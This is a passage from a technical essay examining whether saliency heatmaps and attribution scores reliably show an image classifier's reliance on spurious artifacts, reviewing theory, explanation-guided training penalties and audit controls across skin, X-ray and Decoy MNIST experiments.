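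### Information that moves to another place

Some heatmaps are computed from a late layer of the network, on the assumption that each position in that layer still corresponds to the same part of the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks do roughly preserve location.

Suppose the artifact is on the left of the photograph and the tumour is on the right. An early layer adds the artifact signal a to the tumour signal t and stores the sum on the right, so that h_left = 0 and h_right = a + t, and the output is h_right. A heatmap of this layer puts all the relevance on the right, where the tumour is, so artifact relevance is 0%. Tracing the output back to the pixels would give 50%.

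Grad-CAM can misplace attribution even when the signals stay where they are, because it gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. Suppose a map has a value of 1 at the artifact and 3 at one background position, and the output depends only on the value at the artifact. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the weight is 0.5. Multiplying the map by this weight gives 0.5 at the artifact and 1.5 at the background, so the artifact gets 25% of the heatmap even though it determines the whole output.

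Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a trained VGG16 network, modified so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect its output. The correct class was still among its five highest-scoring ones for 87.0% of ImageNet images. Grad-CAM and several related methods nevertheless highlighted a large part of those bottom rows. Rao and colleagues found the same fault with their disconnected images. This fault is usually described as a source of false alarms, but attribution in the wrong place also adds to the heatmap's total and so reduces the share that falls on a real artifact.

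In vision transformers, every layer can move information between patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large, well-trained transformers use some patches, which tend to lie in uninformative areas such as plain background, to store information about the whole image, and discard what those patches originally showed. A simple classifier could identify an image's class much more accurately from one of these patches than from an ordinary one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the storage patches to a small set of neurons and showed that activating those neurons at other positions could make storage patches appear there. A bright spot in an attention map may therefore show where the network stored information rather than where the information came from.

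One remedy is to add register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image and give the network somewhere else to store this information. The attention maps then look cleaner, but Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that these maps can also be misleading. They restricted the last layer to using only the image patches in four sizes of DINOv2, a family of transformers from Meta. In the two smaller models, with 21 and 86 million parameters, this barely changed how the outputs for different images related to each other. In the largest, with 1.1 billion, the restricted and full outputs had little in common. For one image, their cosine similarity was −0.0092, so the attention map over the patches described a vector almost unrelated to the real output.

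None of these transformer experiments used a planted artifact, so we don't know how much the relevance assigned to an artifact would change. The problem should be smaller for methods that trace the output back through every layer to the pixels.

### Shortcuts that use the artifact's absence

If a network has learned that a lesion without a band-aid is probably malignant, the photographs where it applies this rule have no band-aid region to score, as with the missing red square on the sheep. Even in photographs with band-aids, the heatmap may not show the shortcut if it explains the wrong class.

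Suppose the benign logit is always 1 and the malignant logit is 3 − 4a, where a is 1 if the image contains a band-aid and 0 otherwise. Without the band-aid, the malignant logit is 3 and the network predicts "malignant". Adding the band-aid lowers that logit to −1 and changes the prediction to "benign", but a heatmap for the benign logit assigns the band-aid no relevance.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, produced this kind of failure in a real network. They added a colourful patch to every benign skin photograph in the training data and to none of the malignant ones. One network had ordinary training. A second had an added penalty for attribution on the patch in the heatmap for the correct class, which was always "benign" when there was a patch. A third had the penalty on the heatmaps for both classes. These are averages over five training runs, with artifact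 relevance measured on benign photographs with the patch:

| Training | Artifact relevance | Malignant photographs right, no patch | Same photographs right, patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the correct class | 8% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both classes | 7% | 88% | 43% |

The second network's score fell by four fifths, yet adding a patch still made it miss most of the cancers it had recognised. Even on the malignant photographs with a patch, artifact relevance was only 13%. The third network had nearly the same score as the second on benign photographs but recognised two and a half times as many of the patched cancers.

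Hesse and colleagues conclude that the penalty on both classes removed the bias, because accuracy on photographs without patches was 81%, the same as for a network trained without patches. That conclusion seems too generous, because adding a patch still reduced the third network's accuracy on malignant photographs from 88% to 43%. Some of the drop might come from the patch hiding skin or looking unfamiliar next to a tumour, but they don't report how the network trained without patches performs on this test.

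Hesse and colleagues recommend also explaining each class on images that belong to other classes. In a simpler experiment, they trained a tiny network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. For an image without a green pixel, integrated gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels. For an image with a green pixel, they explained the same "no green" output, and the green pixel got a clearly negative attribution. They caution that a negative attribution doesn't prove that the network uses the feature's absence, since heatmaps are noisy. In the skin experiment, computing the extra heatmaps roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

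Networks trained on ordinary photographs also use the absence of features to some extent. Hesse and colleagues took images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and pasted in patches that suppress an important channel. This changed 84% of its predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect came from new evidence the patches introduced. When the patches could only suppress activations, 8.2% of predictions changed, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

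### Features that work together

A network may use an artifact only in combination with another feature. Suppose the output is f = a × t, where a is the artifact, t is the other feature, and each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. When both are present, removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so by that standard each is responsible for all of it. But SHAP and integrated gradients produce attributions that must sum to 1 here, so each feature gets 0.5.

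The artifact's share shrinks further as more features are combined with it. If the output is the product of the artifact and nine other features, all equal to 1, the artifact's share is 10%, and removing it still reduces the output to zero. A correction that makes the network require more features to be present before it responds to the artifact could therefore lower the score from 50% to 10% without making the artifact any less necessary in these photographs.

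The artifact's attribution can even disappear completely. Compare two networks:

f = a(2t − 1)

g = t

The first uses the artifact as evidence for melanoma if there is a tumour and against it if there isn't. The second ignores the artifact. Here are the results for a photograph that has both, with a baseline that has neither:

| | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to the artifact | 0 | 0 |
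| Attribution to the tumour | 1 | 1 |
| Output without the artifact | 0 | 1 |

SHAP and integrated gradients both give these attributions. SHAP averages the effect of adding the artifact before the tumour (−1) and after it (+1), which gives zero. Integrated gradients averages the artifact's gradient along the path from the baseline to the photograph. That gradient rises steadily from −1 to +1, so its average is also zero. Nobody could tell from the heatmap which network produced it, but they could find out by removing the artifact once.

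Averaging over a test set doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half the photographs have both the artifact and the tumour, the other half have neither, and SHAP fills in missing features from this same set. The artifact's SHAP value in network f is then zero in every photograph. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a more striking case where a feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point even though the output clearly varies with the feature across those points. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, and the outputs for these can cancel out the rest.

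Their solution is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the averages, which breaks up the usual combinations. They prove that if a feature's SHAP values are zero for all the combinations this can produce, the function does not depend on that feature for those combinations. In the example, shuffling adds photographs with only the artifact or only the tumour, and in both the artifact's SHAP value is −0.5. Shuffling every pixel separately would turn the photographs into noise, so for images the closest equivalent is a test set in which the artifact appears regardless of the class.

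### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline (or its average output over the baselines, if there are several). It is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

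The theorem also requires a moderately rich set of possible models. Knowing how a model behaves close to one image must leave open how it behaves further away, which is easily true of neural networks. Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when a feature changes, for example that it rises or that it stays the same. The theorem says that no decision rule can guarantee better results than guessing:

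sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the response when it exists, and specificity is how often it reports no response when there is none. Both are worst cases over the possible models. Ignoring the heatmap and answering "relies on it" at random 90% of the time would give a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, which reaches the limit.

Suppose a model has a single feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image. A complete method must give that feature an attribution of 1, whether the output at the image is rising, flat or falling as the feature increases. The attribution measures the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't show how the output responds to small changes in the feature at the image. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to spurious features such as watermarks and extend it from single features to groups, which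 makes it relevant to the pixels inside an artifact mask.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the theorem's two requirements, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead describes the theorem as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The guarantee fails only because some possible model would defeat the rule. Training might rarely produce such a model, so heatmaps may still be useful for some trained networks. However, Bilodeau and colleagues report experiments with image networks in which inferences from attributions were close to chance, so the problem isn't confined to invented functions. The worst case becomes more relevant when a correction directly optimises the heatmap, because this favours models with low scores whatever the reason for them. People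 can also deliberately alter a model so that its heatmaps look harmless while its predictions hardly change.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. For network f, gradient times input would give the artifact a third of the attribution. But as the saturation example showed, gradients can miss an artifact for other reasons.

### When a low attribution does mean low reliance

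The inference works for a linear model. If f = w₁a + w₂t and the baseline is zero, the artifact's attribution is w₁a, which is exactly how much the output falls when someone removes the artifact. It also works for an additive model, where each feature contributes separately through its own curve, as long as "removing" a feature means setting it to its baseline value. Both cases require the attribution rather than its share. In the linear model f = 2a + 8t, with a and t positive, increasing t lowers the artifact's share but leaves its attribution at 2a.

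For nearly linear models, we can calculate how wrong the attribution could be. Let M be the most that the artifact's gradient can change when t changes by 1. In the two-feature examples, integrated gradients measure the artifact's gradient while t rises from 0 to 1, but removing the artifact from the photograph depends on its gradient with t fixed at 1. At a point α along the path, these two gradients differ by at most M(1 − α). Averaging over the path gives:

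|effect of removal − attribution| ≤ M / 2

For f = a × t, M is 1 and the error is 0.5. For f = a(2t − 1), M is 2 and the error is 1. Both errors are as large as the bound allows. If M were 0.1 and the attribution were zero, removing the artifact would change the output by at most 0.05.

The model has to be limited in how much its slopes can vary, as well as in how steep they can be. Bilodeau and colleagues show that their result still holds when only steepness is limited, and network f has only moderate slopes, never above about 2.2 for values of a and t between 0 and 1.

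Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different definition. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model is known to have low gradients and curvature. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. A guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input can also make it informative.

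Bilodeau and colleagues' results are for tables of data rather than images, and they concern what we can infer for every model in a class. A particular skin-cancer network might behave almost linearly when a ruler appears, even though networks in general don't have to. But checking this would require running the network on a range of photographs with and without rulers, and those runs would already measure its reliance on them. They likewise find that evaluating the model repeatedly can answer a specific enough question better than an attribution method.

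## Does training the heatmap off the artifact change what the model does?

Some corrections work directly on the heatmap. People mark the artifact in the training images, and training penalises any attribution inside the mark. This is one form of explanation-guided training, which uses human-marked regions to steer what a model relies on. Artifact relevance should be low afterwards because the training pushes it down, so a low value doesn't by itself show that the network has stopped using the artifact.

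### A penalty on gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the version that most later work builds on. For a single image, their loss is

loss = −log p_y + λ₁ Σ_i (A_i × ∂/∂x_i Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j²

Here p_k is the probability of class k, y is the correct class, the θ_j are the network's weights, and A_i is 1 if pixel i lies in the artifact mask and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises wrong answers, as in ordinary training. The second adds up the squared gradients inside the mask. The third, known as weight decay, penalises large weights.

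Ross and colleagues reason that if an explanation faithfully describes a network's behaviour, constraining the explanation should constrain the behaviour too. But the gradient only describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the image, and removing a ruler is a much larger one.

The penalty can also be weak when the artifact strongly affects the logits, because it uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities. With two classes, that gradient equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits, where p is the probability of either class. The penalty is therefore near full strength when the network is confident and zero at p = 0.5.

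Even so, the penalty worked in the original experiments. In Decoy MNIST, each handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in training but is random in testing. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. Penalising the gradient on the squares raised accuracy to that level.

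In another experiment, Ross and colleagues combined tumour measurements with unrelated flower measurements that correlated with the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A network trained with the penalty was almost equally accurate with and without them.

A low gradient on the squares would have been much weaker evidence than these accuracy figures, since the loss asks for exactly that.

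### Why a score weakens once it becomes a target

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise it. Ordinary training doesn't directly favour a low share of the heatmap on the ruler. Training that penalises this share favours every function that fits the labels and keeps the share low, including functions that still use the ruler.

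Suppose an artifact has strength a, which is 0 in training images without the artifact and 1 in those with it, and contributes f = 3a² − 2a³ to the logit. The gradient of f with respect to a is 6a − 6a².

| Artifact strength | Contribution to the logit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty is zero on every training image, yet adding the artifact raises the logit by 1. Multiplying f by ten would make that effect ten times as large and leave the penalty at zero. As with saturation, integrated gradients with a baseline of a = 0 would assign the artifact its full contribution. But a check that uses the same attribution method as the training would miss the artifact's effect.

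*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in a small trained network. The data had two features, and the network was supposed to ignore the second. With the gradient penalty, the network was insensitive to that feature at all the training points, but its decision boundary still curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. A mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model in the same paper also suggests that the penalty works away from the training data only if the model is very smooth. That much smoothing can make it harder to learn the features that matter.

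### Clothes pasted onto photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues tested how closely changes in the heatmap match changes in the model's behaviour. They pasted small pictures of clothing in ten classes from Fashion-MNIST onto colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and trained networks to name the clothing. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a particular type of background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

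They compared four additions to ordinary training, all of which use the outline of the clothing:

| Name | What training adds |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify a copy of the image that shows only the clothing on a uniform background |
| Uncertainty | Give all ten classes equal probability when the clothing is covered |
| Invariance | Reduce the share of attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | Make the heatmap resemble the outline of the clothing |

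Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the network's input images, while Invariance and Alignment constrain its gradient heatmap. The main measure of the heatmap was the share of absolute attribution on the clothing. For a gradient heatmap of the correct class, the Invariance penalty is 1 minus this share, so Invariance directly optimizes the quantity used to test it.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured behaviour by accuracy on images where the shortcut was random. Invariance and Alignment raised the clothing's share of the heatmap by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency changed the heatmaps less but raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. Uncertainty rarely helped. These averages include weak shortcuts, which left little to correct.

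The experimenters chose the strength of each addition by accuracy on images with random shortcuts. This favours all four methods, but the attribution penalties still gained little.

They also showed the ResNet18 networks images containing only the clothing or only the shortcut. A network that ignores the shortcut should get about 10% of the shortcut-only images right, the rate expected from guessing. The uncorrected networks trained with coloured squares did better on the squares alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square matched the clothing in only half of the training images. Sufficiency shifted the networks towards the clothing most reliably, both for the squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

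Sufficiency has an advantage with the coloured square, because a network can't use the square to classify an image that doesn't contain it. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing and so remains when everything but the clothing is removed.

The share of attribution on the clothing can rise without artifact relevance falling. Suppose 40% of the attribution falls on the clothing, 10% on the coloured square and 50% on the rest of the photograph. If training changes these shares to 54%, 10% and 36%, the clothing gains 14 points while artifact relevance stays at 10%. A rise in one must lower the other only in the background experiment, where everything outside the clothing is part of the artifact. The 14-point gain therefore doesn't show that attribution to the artifact fell.

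How much the heatmaps improved also depended on the attribution method. The improvement seen with the plain gradient carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. Gains were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which Dembinsky and colleagues computed by covering parts of the image.

Another test compared the heatmaps with the networks' responses by covering the highest-ranked pixels first and, in a separate run, the lowest-ranked first. If the ranking is accurate, the prediction should change much sooner in the first run. For ResNet18 with coloured squares that matched the clothing 95% of the time, combining all four additions improved accuracy, increased reliance on the clothing and moved the heatmaps towards it. But the heatmaps' rankings became less accurate for all the attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that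 the heatmaps had moved further towards the clothing than the model's behaviour had.

This test doesn't show whether a network uses the right features, because a heatmap concentrated on the square would pass if the square determined the prediction. Sufficiency often made the rankings less accurate even where it improved behaviour.

### The same mismatch in chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) reported a similar mismatch years earlier in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from two directions. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in testing 90% came from the other. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

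For one of their corrections, ActDiff, the researchers made a copy of each training image with the pixels outside the boxes shuffled, and penalised the difference between the network's late-layer activations for the original and the copy. This method doesn't use a heatmap. Another correction, GradMask, penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to pixels outside the boxes. They also tried the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

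To score a heatmap, they selected as many of its highest pixels as the boxes contained and computed the overlap (IoU) between the two regions:

| Training | AUC | Overlap, integrated gradients | Overlap, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| *Right for the Right Reasons* | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The ordinary network did far worse than guessing because the view was now associated with the wrong answer. ActDiff improved AUC the most, but its heatmaps overlapped least with the boxes, so choosing a network by heatmap overlap would have ruled out the one with the highest AUC.

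GradMask had the best heatmaps, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. That was still an increase from 0.20, which suggests that the network relied on the view much less than before. However, it didn't learn to recognise pneumonia well enough to make up for that.

The last row is weak evidence about the penalty of Ross and colleagues, because the penalty may have had almost no effect. An automatic search set its strength to 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, while the original experiments mostly used 1,000, although the two values aren't directly comparable across such different data.

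As in the clothing experiment, the overlap measures attention to the right region, not to an artifact. The direction of an X-ray changes the whole image, including the part inside the boxes, so no mask could separate its effects from the signs of disease. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image.

In two other experiments, heatmaps and accuracy did improve together, though not always in proportion. One task was to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospitals, with the hospital as the shortcut. ActDiff raised the overlap for integrated gradients from 0.33 to 0.58, but raised AUC only from 0.70 to 0.73. A network trained without the shortcut reached an AUC of 0.93. The other task used artificial images with one or two crosses and a small box whose position revealed the answer during training. Networks with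 higher overlap tended to have higher AUC. The box was a separate object in a known place, which is the easiest case for a heatmap.

These corrections also needed data in which the shortcut failed, which Viviano and colleagues used to choose the strength of each penalty. When they repeated the pneumonia experiment with validation data that had the same imbalance as the training data, and set every strength to 1, the gains disappeared. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.37, GradMask 0.37 and ActDiff 0.33. Anyone with data in which the shortcut fails can also use it to measure reliance directly.

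### When the penalty does reduce reliance

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six corrections and found clear successes on Decoy MNIST. They measured how strongly each network's heatmaps highlighted the grey squares, using three attribution methods:

| Training | Test accuracy | Gradient score | Grad-CAM score | LIME score |
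|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Penalty on gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Added counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

A network trained on digits without squares also got 98.8% right, so the gradient penalty seems to have removed nearly all the harm the squares did. The scores fell for all three attribution methods, which is some evidence that the penalty did more than keep the squares out of one method's heatmaps.

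Each penalty reduced its own score the most. The gradient score of 0.0% also adds little to the accuracy result, because training with counterexamples (extra images that break the link between the square and the digit) worked just as well but left a score of 7.3%. LIME still highlighted the squares in all the corrected networks, even those the squares no longer seemed to mislead.

The results on skin photographs were less clear. A penalty on Grad-CAM cut the Grad-CAM score for coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues needed a test that adds or removes the patches before treating the lower score as proof that the correction was useful. In an example image, the heatmap for a network trained with the gradient penalty highlighted the dark corners of the photograph instead, so the network may have replaced one artifact with another.

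An improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the marked regions were responsible for it, either. Friedrich and colleagues also tried arbitrary masks on Decoy MNIST. With the gradient penalty, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with arbitrary masks and 19.9 with correct ones, so the mask's position clearly mattered. With the method that Rieger and colleagues used on band-aids, accuracy rose by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so most of that method's benefit here must have come from something other than the mask's position.

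### Changing the artifact during training

Heo and colleagues propose changing the marked pixels during training and requiring the network to keep giving the right answer. In one version, an algorithm searches for the change that increases the loss most. Another version computes bounds on the logits for every change up to a chosen size and trains the network on the worst case. Both act on the network's output, so they don't depend on a heatmap being faithful.

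They tested this on a harder Decoy MNIST, in which a coloured decoy fills half the image and can be on either side. They also measured the gradient on the decoy in the training images, both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit:

| Training | Accuracy, worst digit | Gradient on decoy | Relative to digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | not given | not given |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
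| Bounds on the logits | 47.6% | 6.7 | 0.05 |
| Both | 95.0% | low | low |

The gradient on the decoy was about 2,900 times smaller after training with the gradient penalty than after training with bounds, but about five times larger relative to the gradient on the digit. Artifact relevance is a relative measure, so it would favour the network trained with bounds, even though the two networks had nearly the same accuracy on their worst digit. Heo and colleagues think the gradient penalty also suppressed the response to the digit, while training with bounds didn't fully suppress the response to so many decoy pixels.

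Their mathematical example shows why a model can keep relying on a large artifact even when training adds noise to it. Suppose D marked features each reveal the answer exactly, while the one legitimate feature is the answer plus noise with a variance of 1/K. If training adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each marked feature, the best linear model gives the marked features a combined weight of D / (D + K). For K = 10, this weight is 9% with one marked feature and 99% with 990, because averaging over many features removes most of the added noise.

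Training on altered artifacts did not fully remove reliance on them in skin photographs. Heo and colleagues took benign images with a coloured patch and replaced the patch with its average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained by searching for the worst change, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with bounds. The results varied a lot between training runs. Heo and colleagues don't report this test for the gradient penalty.

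### A penalty that covers the surrounding region

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) goes back to penalising the gradient, but uses its largest value over a range of changes to the marked pixels. The method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". In the example f = 3a² − 2a³, it would detect the gradient of 1.5 at a = 0.5.

A low value of this penalty limits reliance on the artifact. If the gradient inside the mask never exceeds δ for any change up to size ε, such a change can alter the output by at most δ × ε. The published proof gives a looser bound and assumes that a small gradient implies small curvature, which isn't generally true. The δ × ε bound doesn't need that assumption, but it covers removing the artifact only if ε is at least as large as the change that removal makes.

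Finding the largest gradient exactly is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it using random sampling, a search or certified bounds. On a version of Decoy MNIST with small corner squares, worst-group accuracy was 22% with ordinary training, 85% with the original gradient penalty and 95% with certified bounds.

They also publish a table labelled as robustness to changes in spurious features. Its numbers are easy to misread, because they are neither accuracies nor changes in the output. Each is the average distance between the certified upper and lower bounds on the gradient of the marked pixels, so it describes how much the gradient could vary, and lower is better. Here are the results for skin photographs, with the same measure for the unmarked pixels and the accuracy in the worst group:

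| Training | Marked pixels | Unmarked pixels | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.45 | 52% |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.0017 | 0.002 | 63% |
| R4, random sampling | 1.4 | 1.6 | 78% |
| R4, search | 0.40 | 0.45 | 67% |
| R4, certified bounds | 0.90 | 1.07 | 72% |

The original penalty gives by far the lowest value for marked pixels, but Ghitu and colleagues point out that this network had become insensitive to the whole image. The most accurate version gives a higher value than ordinary training.

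A low value in this table wouldn't show that the model relies little on the artifact. If f = 5a, the gradient is 5 everywhere and doesn't vary, so the value would be zero even though adding the artifact raises the output by 5. As described, the paper's training algorithms also track changes in the gradient, whereas the loss uses its size. A high value can also be misleading because the certified bounds are loose.

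Some of the improvement credited to these penalties may come from weight decay. When Ghitu and colleagues varied the fraction of Decoy MNIST training images that had masks, the accuracy of the older methods hardly changed, but it dropped quickly when they moved weight decay away from its best setting. The search version of R4 behaved much the same way. The certified version used no weight decay in its main Decoy MNIST experiment, and its accuracy collapsed only when no images had masks.

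## What should be measured alongside the score?

An audit should begin with the model's behaviour. The heatmap comes second, and its score needs several controls.

### Paired images first

The auditor pairs each test image with a copy that differs only in the artifact, adding a ruler to photographs without one and removing it from photographs that have one. Both directions matter because a network can treat the artifact's absence as evidence too. For example, as Bacha and George put their patch on more of the training dogs, their networks got worse at recognising dogs without it.

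For each pair, the auditor records how much the difference between the melanoma and benign logits changes, and whether the prediction flips. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues counts only flips, so it would not register the effect of a ruler that lowers this difference from 8 to 5. The probability of melanoma would only fall from 99.97% to 99.3%, but the same 3-point drop could flip the prediction for a less clear-cut lesion.

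An artifact can have a large effect. Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg compared images of 130 skin lesions with and without ink markings. The markings raised a network's average melanoma score for benign moles from 0.16 to 0.54, Healio reported in *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

Ink is easy to add to a photograph, but a pacemaker is hard to add to an X-ray. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used an image generator to add and remove pacemakers, chest drains and rulers. They tested classifiers whose training data linked the artifact to the diagnosis to different degrees. These are the changes in the predicted probability of an enlarged heart:

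| Enlarged hearts with a pacemaker in training | Average size of change | Average change, pacemaker removed | Average change, pacemaker added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% (balanced) | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Even the balanced network's predictions changed by 0.12 on average, although the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. A change of 0.12 in another network would therefore be weak evidence of a shortcut. Signed averages can also distinguish networks whose predictions change by similar amounts. For rulers in skin photographs, the average size of the change was 0.10 for the 75% network and 0.09 for the balanced one, but adding a ruler raised the predicted probability of malignancy by an average of 0.09 in the first and 0.03 in the second.

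Changing a suspected shortcut feature and counting how many predictions flip can expose a shortcut that doesn't show up in ordinary test results. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using training data with increasingly strong links between the fluid and the direction of the X-ray. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. When a generator changed the direction in the test images, the share of flipped predictions rose from 11% without the link to 47% with the strongest link.

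Insertion needs controls too, since anything pasted onto a photograph covers something and creates new edges. *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) compares the suspected patch with random patches, and with copies of itself whose pixels are shuffled or replaced by their average. If a shuffled ruler has as much effect as a real one, the network isn't responding to the ruler's shape. Another control is an artifact the network can't have learned. Rane and colleagues audited their skin-cancer network for a timestamp that was in none of its training images. Their method gave it almost no importance, even when it was strongly correlated with the microscope lens in the test images.

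### Controls for the heatmap

Artifact relevance should be reported with at least four other numbers: the mask's share of the image, the same region's score in a copy of the image without the artifact, the score of an edge filter, and the score from a network trained on the same task without the shortcut. Scores from copies of the network with random weights are also useful.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, built a statistical test called OSCAR around a comparison between networks. It doesn't need a mask, but it needs three networks:

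- **Test model:** the network under audit.
- **Baseline model:** a network trained on the same task with balanced data, so that the suspected feature doesn't predict the label.
- **Attribute model:** a network trained to recognise the suspected feature itself.

The feature in their experiments was a person's sex. To audit a melanoma classifier for rulers, the attribute model would be a ruler detector.

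Achara and colleagues make a heatmap for each network and test image, usually with Grad-CAM, and divide it into regions. The regions can be squares in a grid, patches that follow the edges in the images, or the 95 areas of a brain atlas. They then average the attribution in each region, rank the regions within each image, and take each region's median rank over the test set. The list of median ranks is the network's rank profile.

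If the test model uses the shortcut, its profile should resemble the attribute model's. But two networks may both favour the middle of a face for unrelated reasons. The main statistic is therefore a partial correlation, which first removes whatever the baseline's profile can predict from the other two. With T for the test model, A for the attribute model and B for the baseline:

partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

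For example, if r_TA is 0.7, r_TB is 0.6 and r_AB is 0.5, the result is 0.58. OSCAR also reports the plain correlation r_TA and a version that removes the baseline's influence from the test model's profile only. To get a p-value, it shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled regions give a correlation at least as strong.

| Task | Common combinations in training | Partial correlation |
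|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs of faces (CelebA) | Blond women, other men | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| Fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Women with fluid, men without | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI (ADNI) | Healthy women, men with the disease | 0.89 |

In the face and X-ray experiments, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the pattern. As Achara and colleagues raised the share of exceptions to 40%, accuracy in the worst group improved and the partial correlation fell, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. A linear probe did not show this change. It predicted sex from one X-ray network's activations with an AUC of 0.92 when the training data were heavily biased and 0.91 when they were balanced.

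These results are encouraging, but two networks can emphasise the same region for different reasons, and Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The p-values may also be too small, because the shuffling treats neighbouring regions as independent, which they aren't when the grid is finer than Grad-CAM's coarse maps. The method also requires the images to line up, which is reasonable for faces and brain scans but not for rulers, which can appear anywhere in an image.

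Achara and colleagues also tested the regions by intervening in the network, reducing the weight of regions associated with sex and increasing the weight of regions associated with the task. For faces, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%, while shuffled weights left it at 21% on average. For X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell slightly in another, despite the high correlations. Anyone with the balanced data that OSCAR needs can also measure each group's accuracy directly, but OSCAR adds a map of which regions to examine.

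### Beating a map that ignores the network

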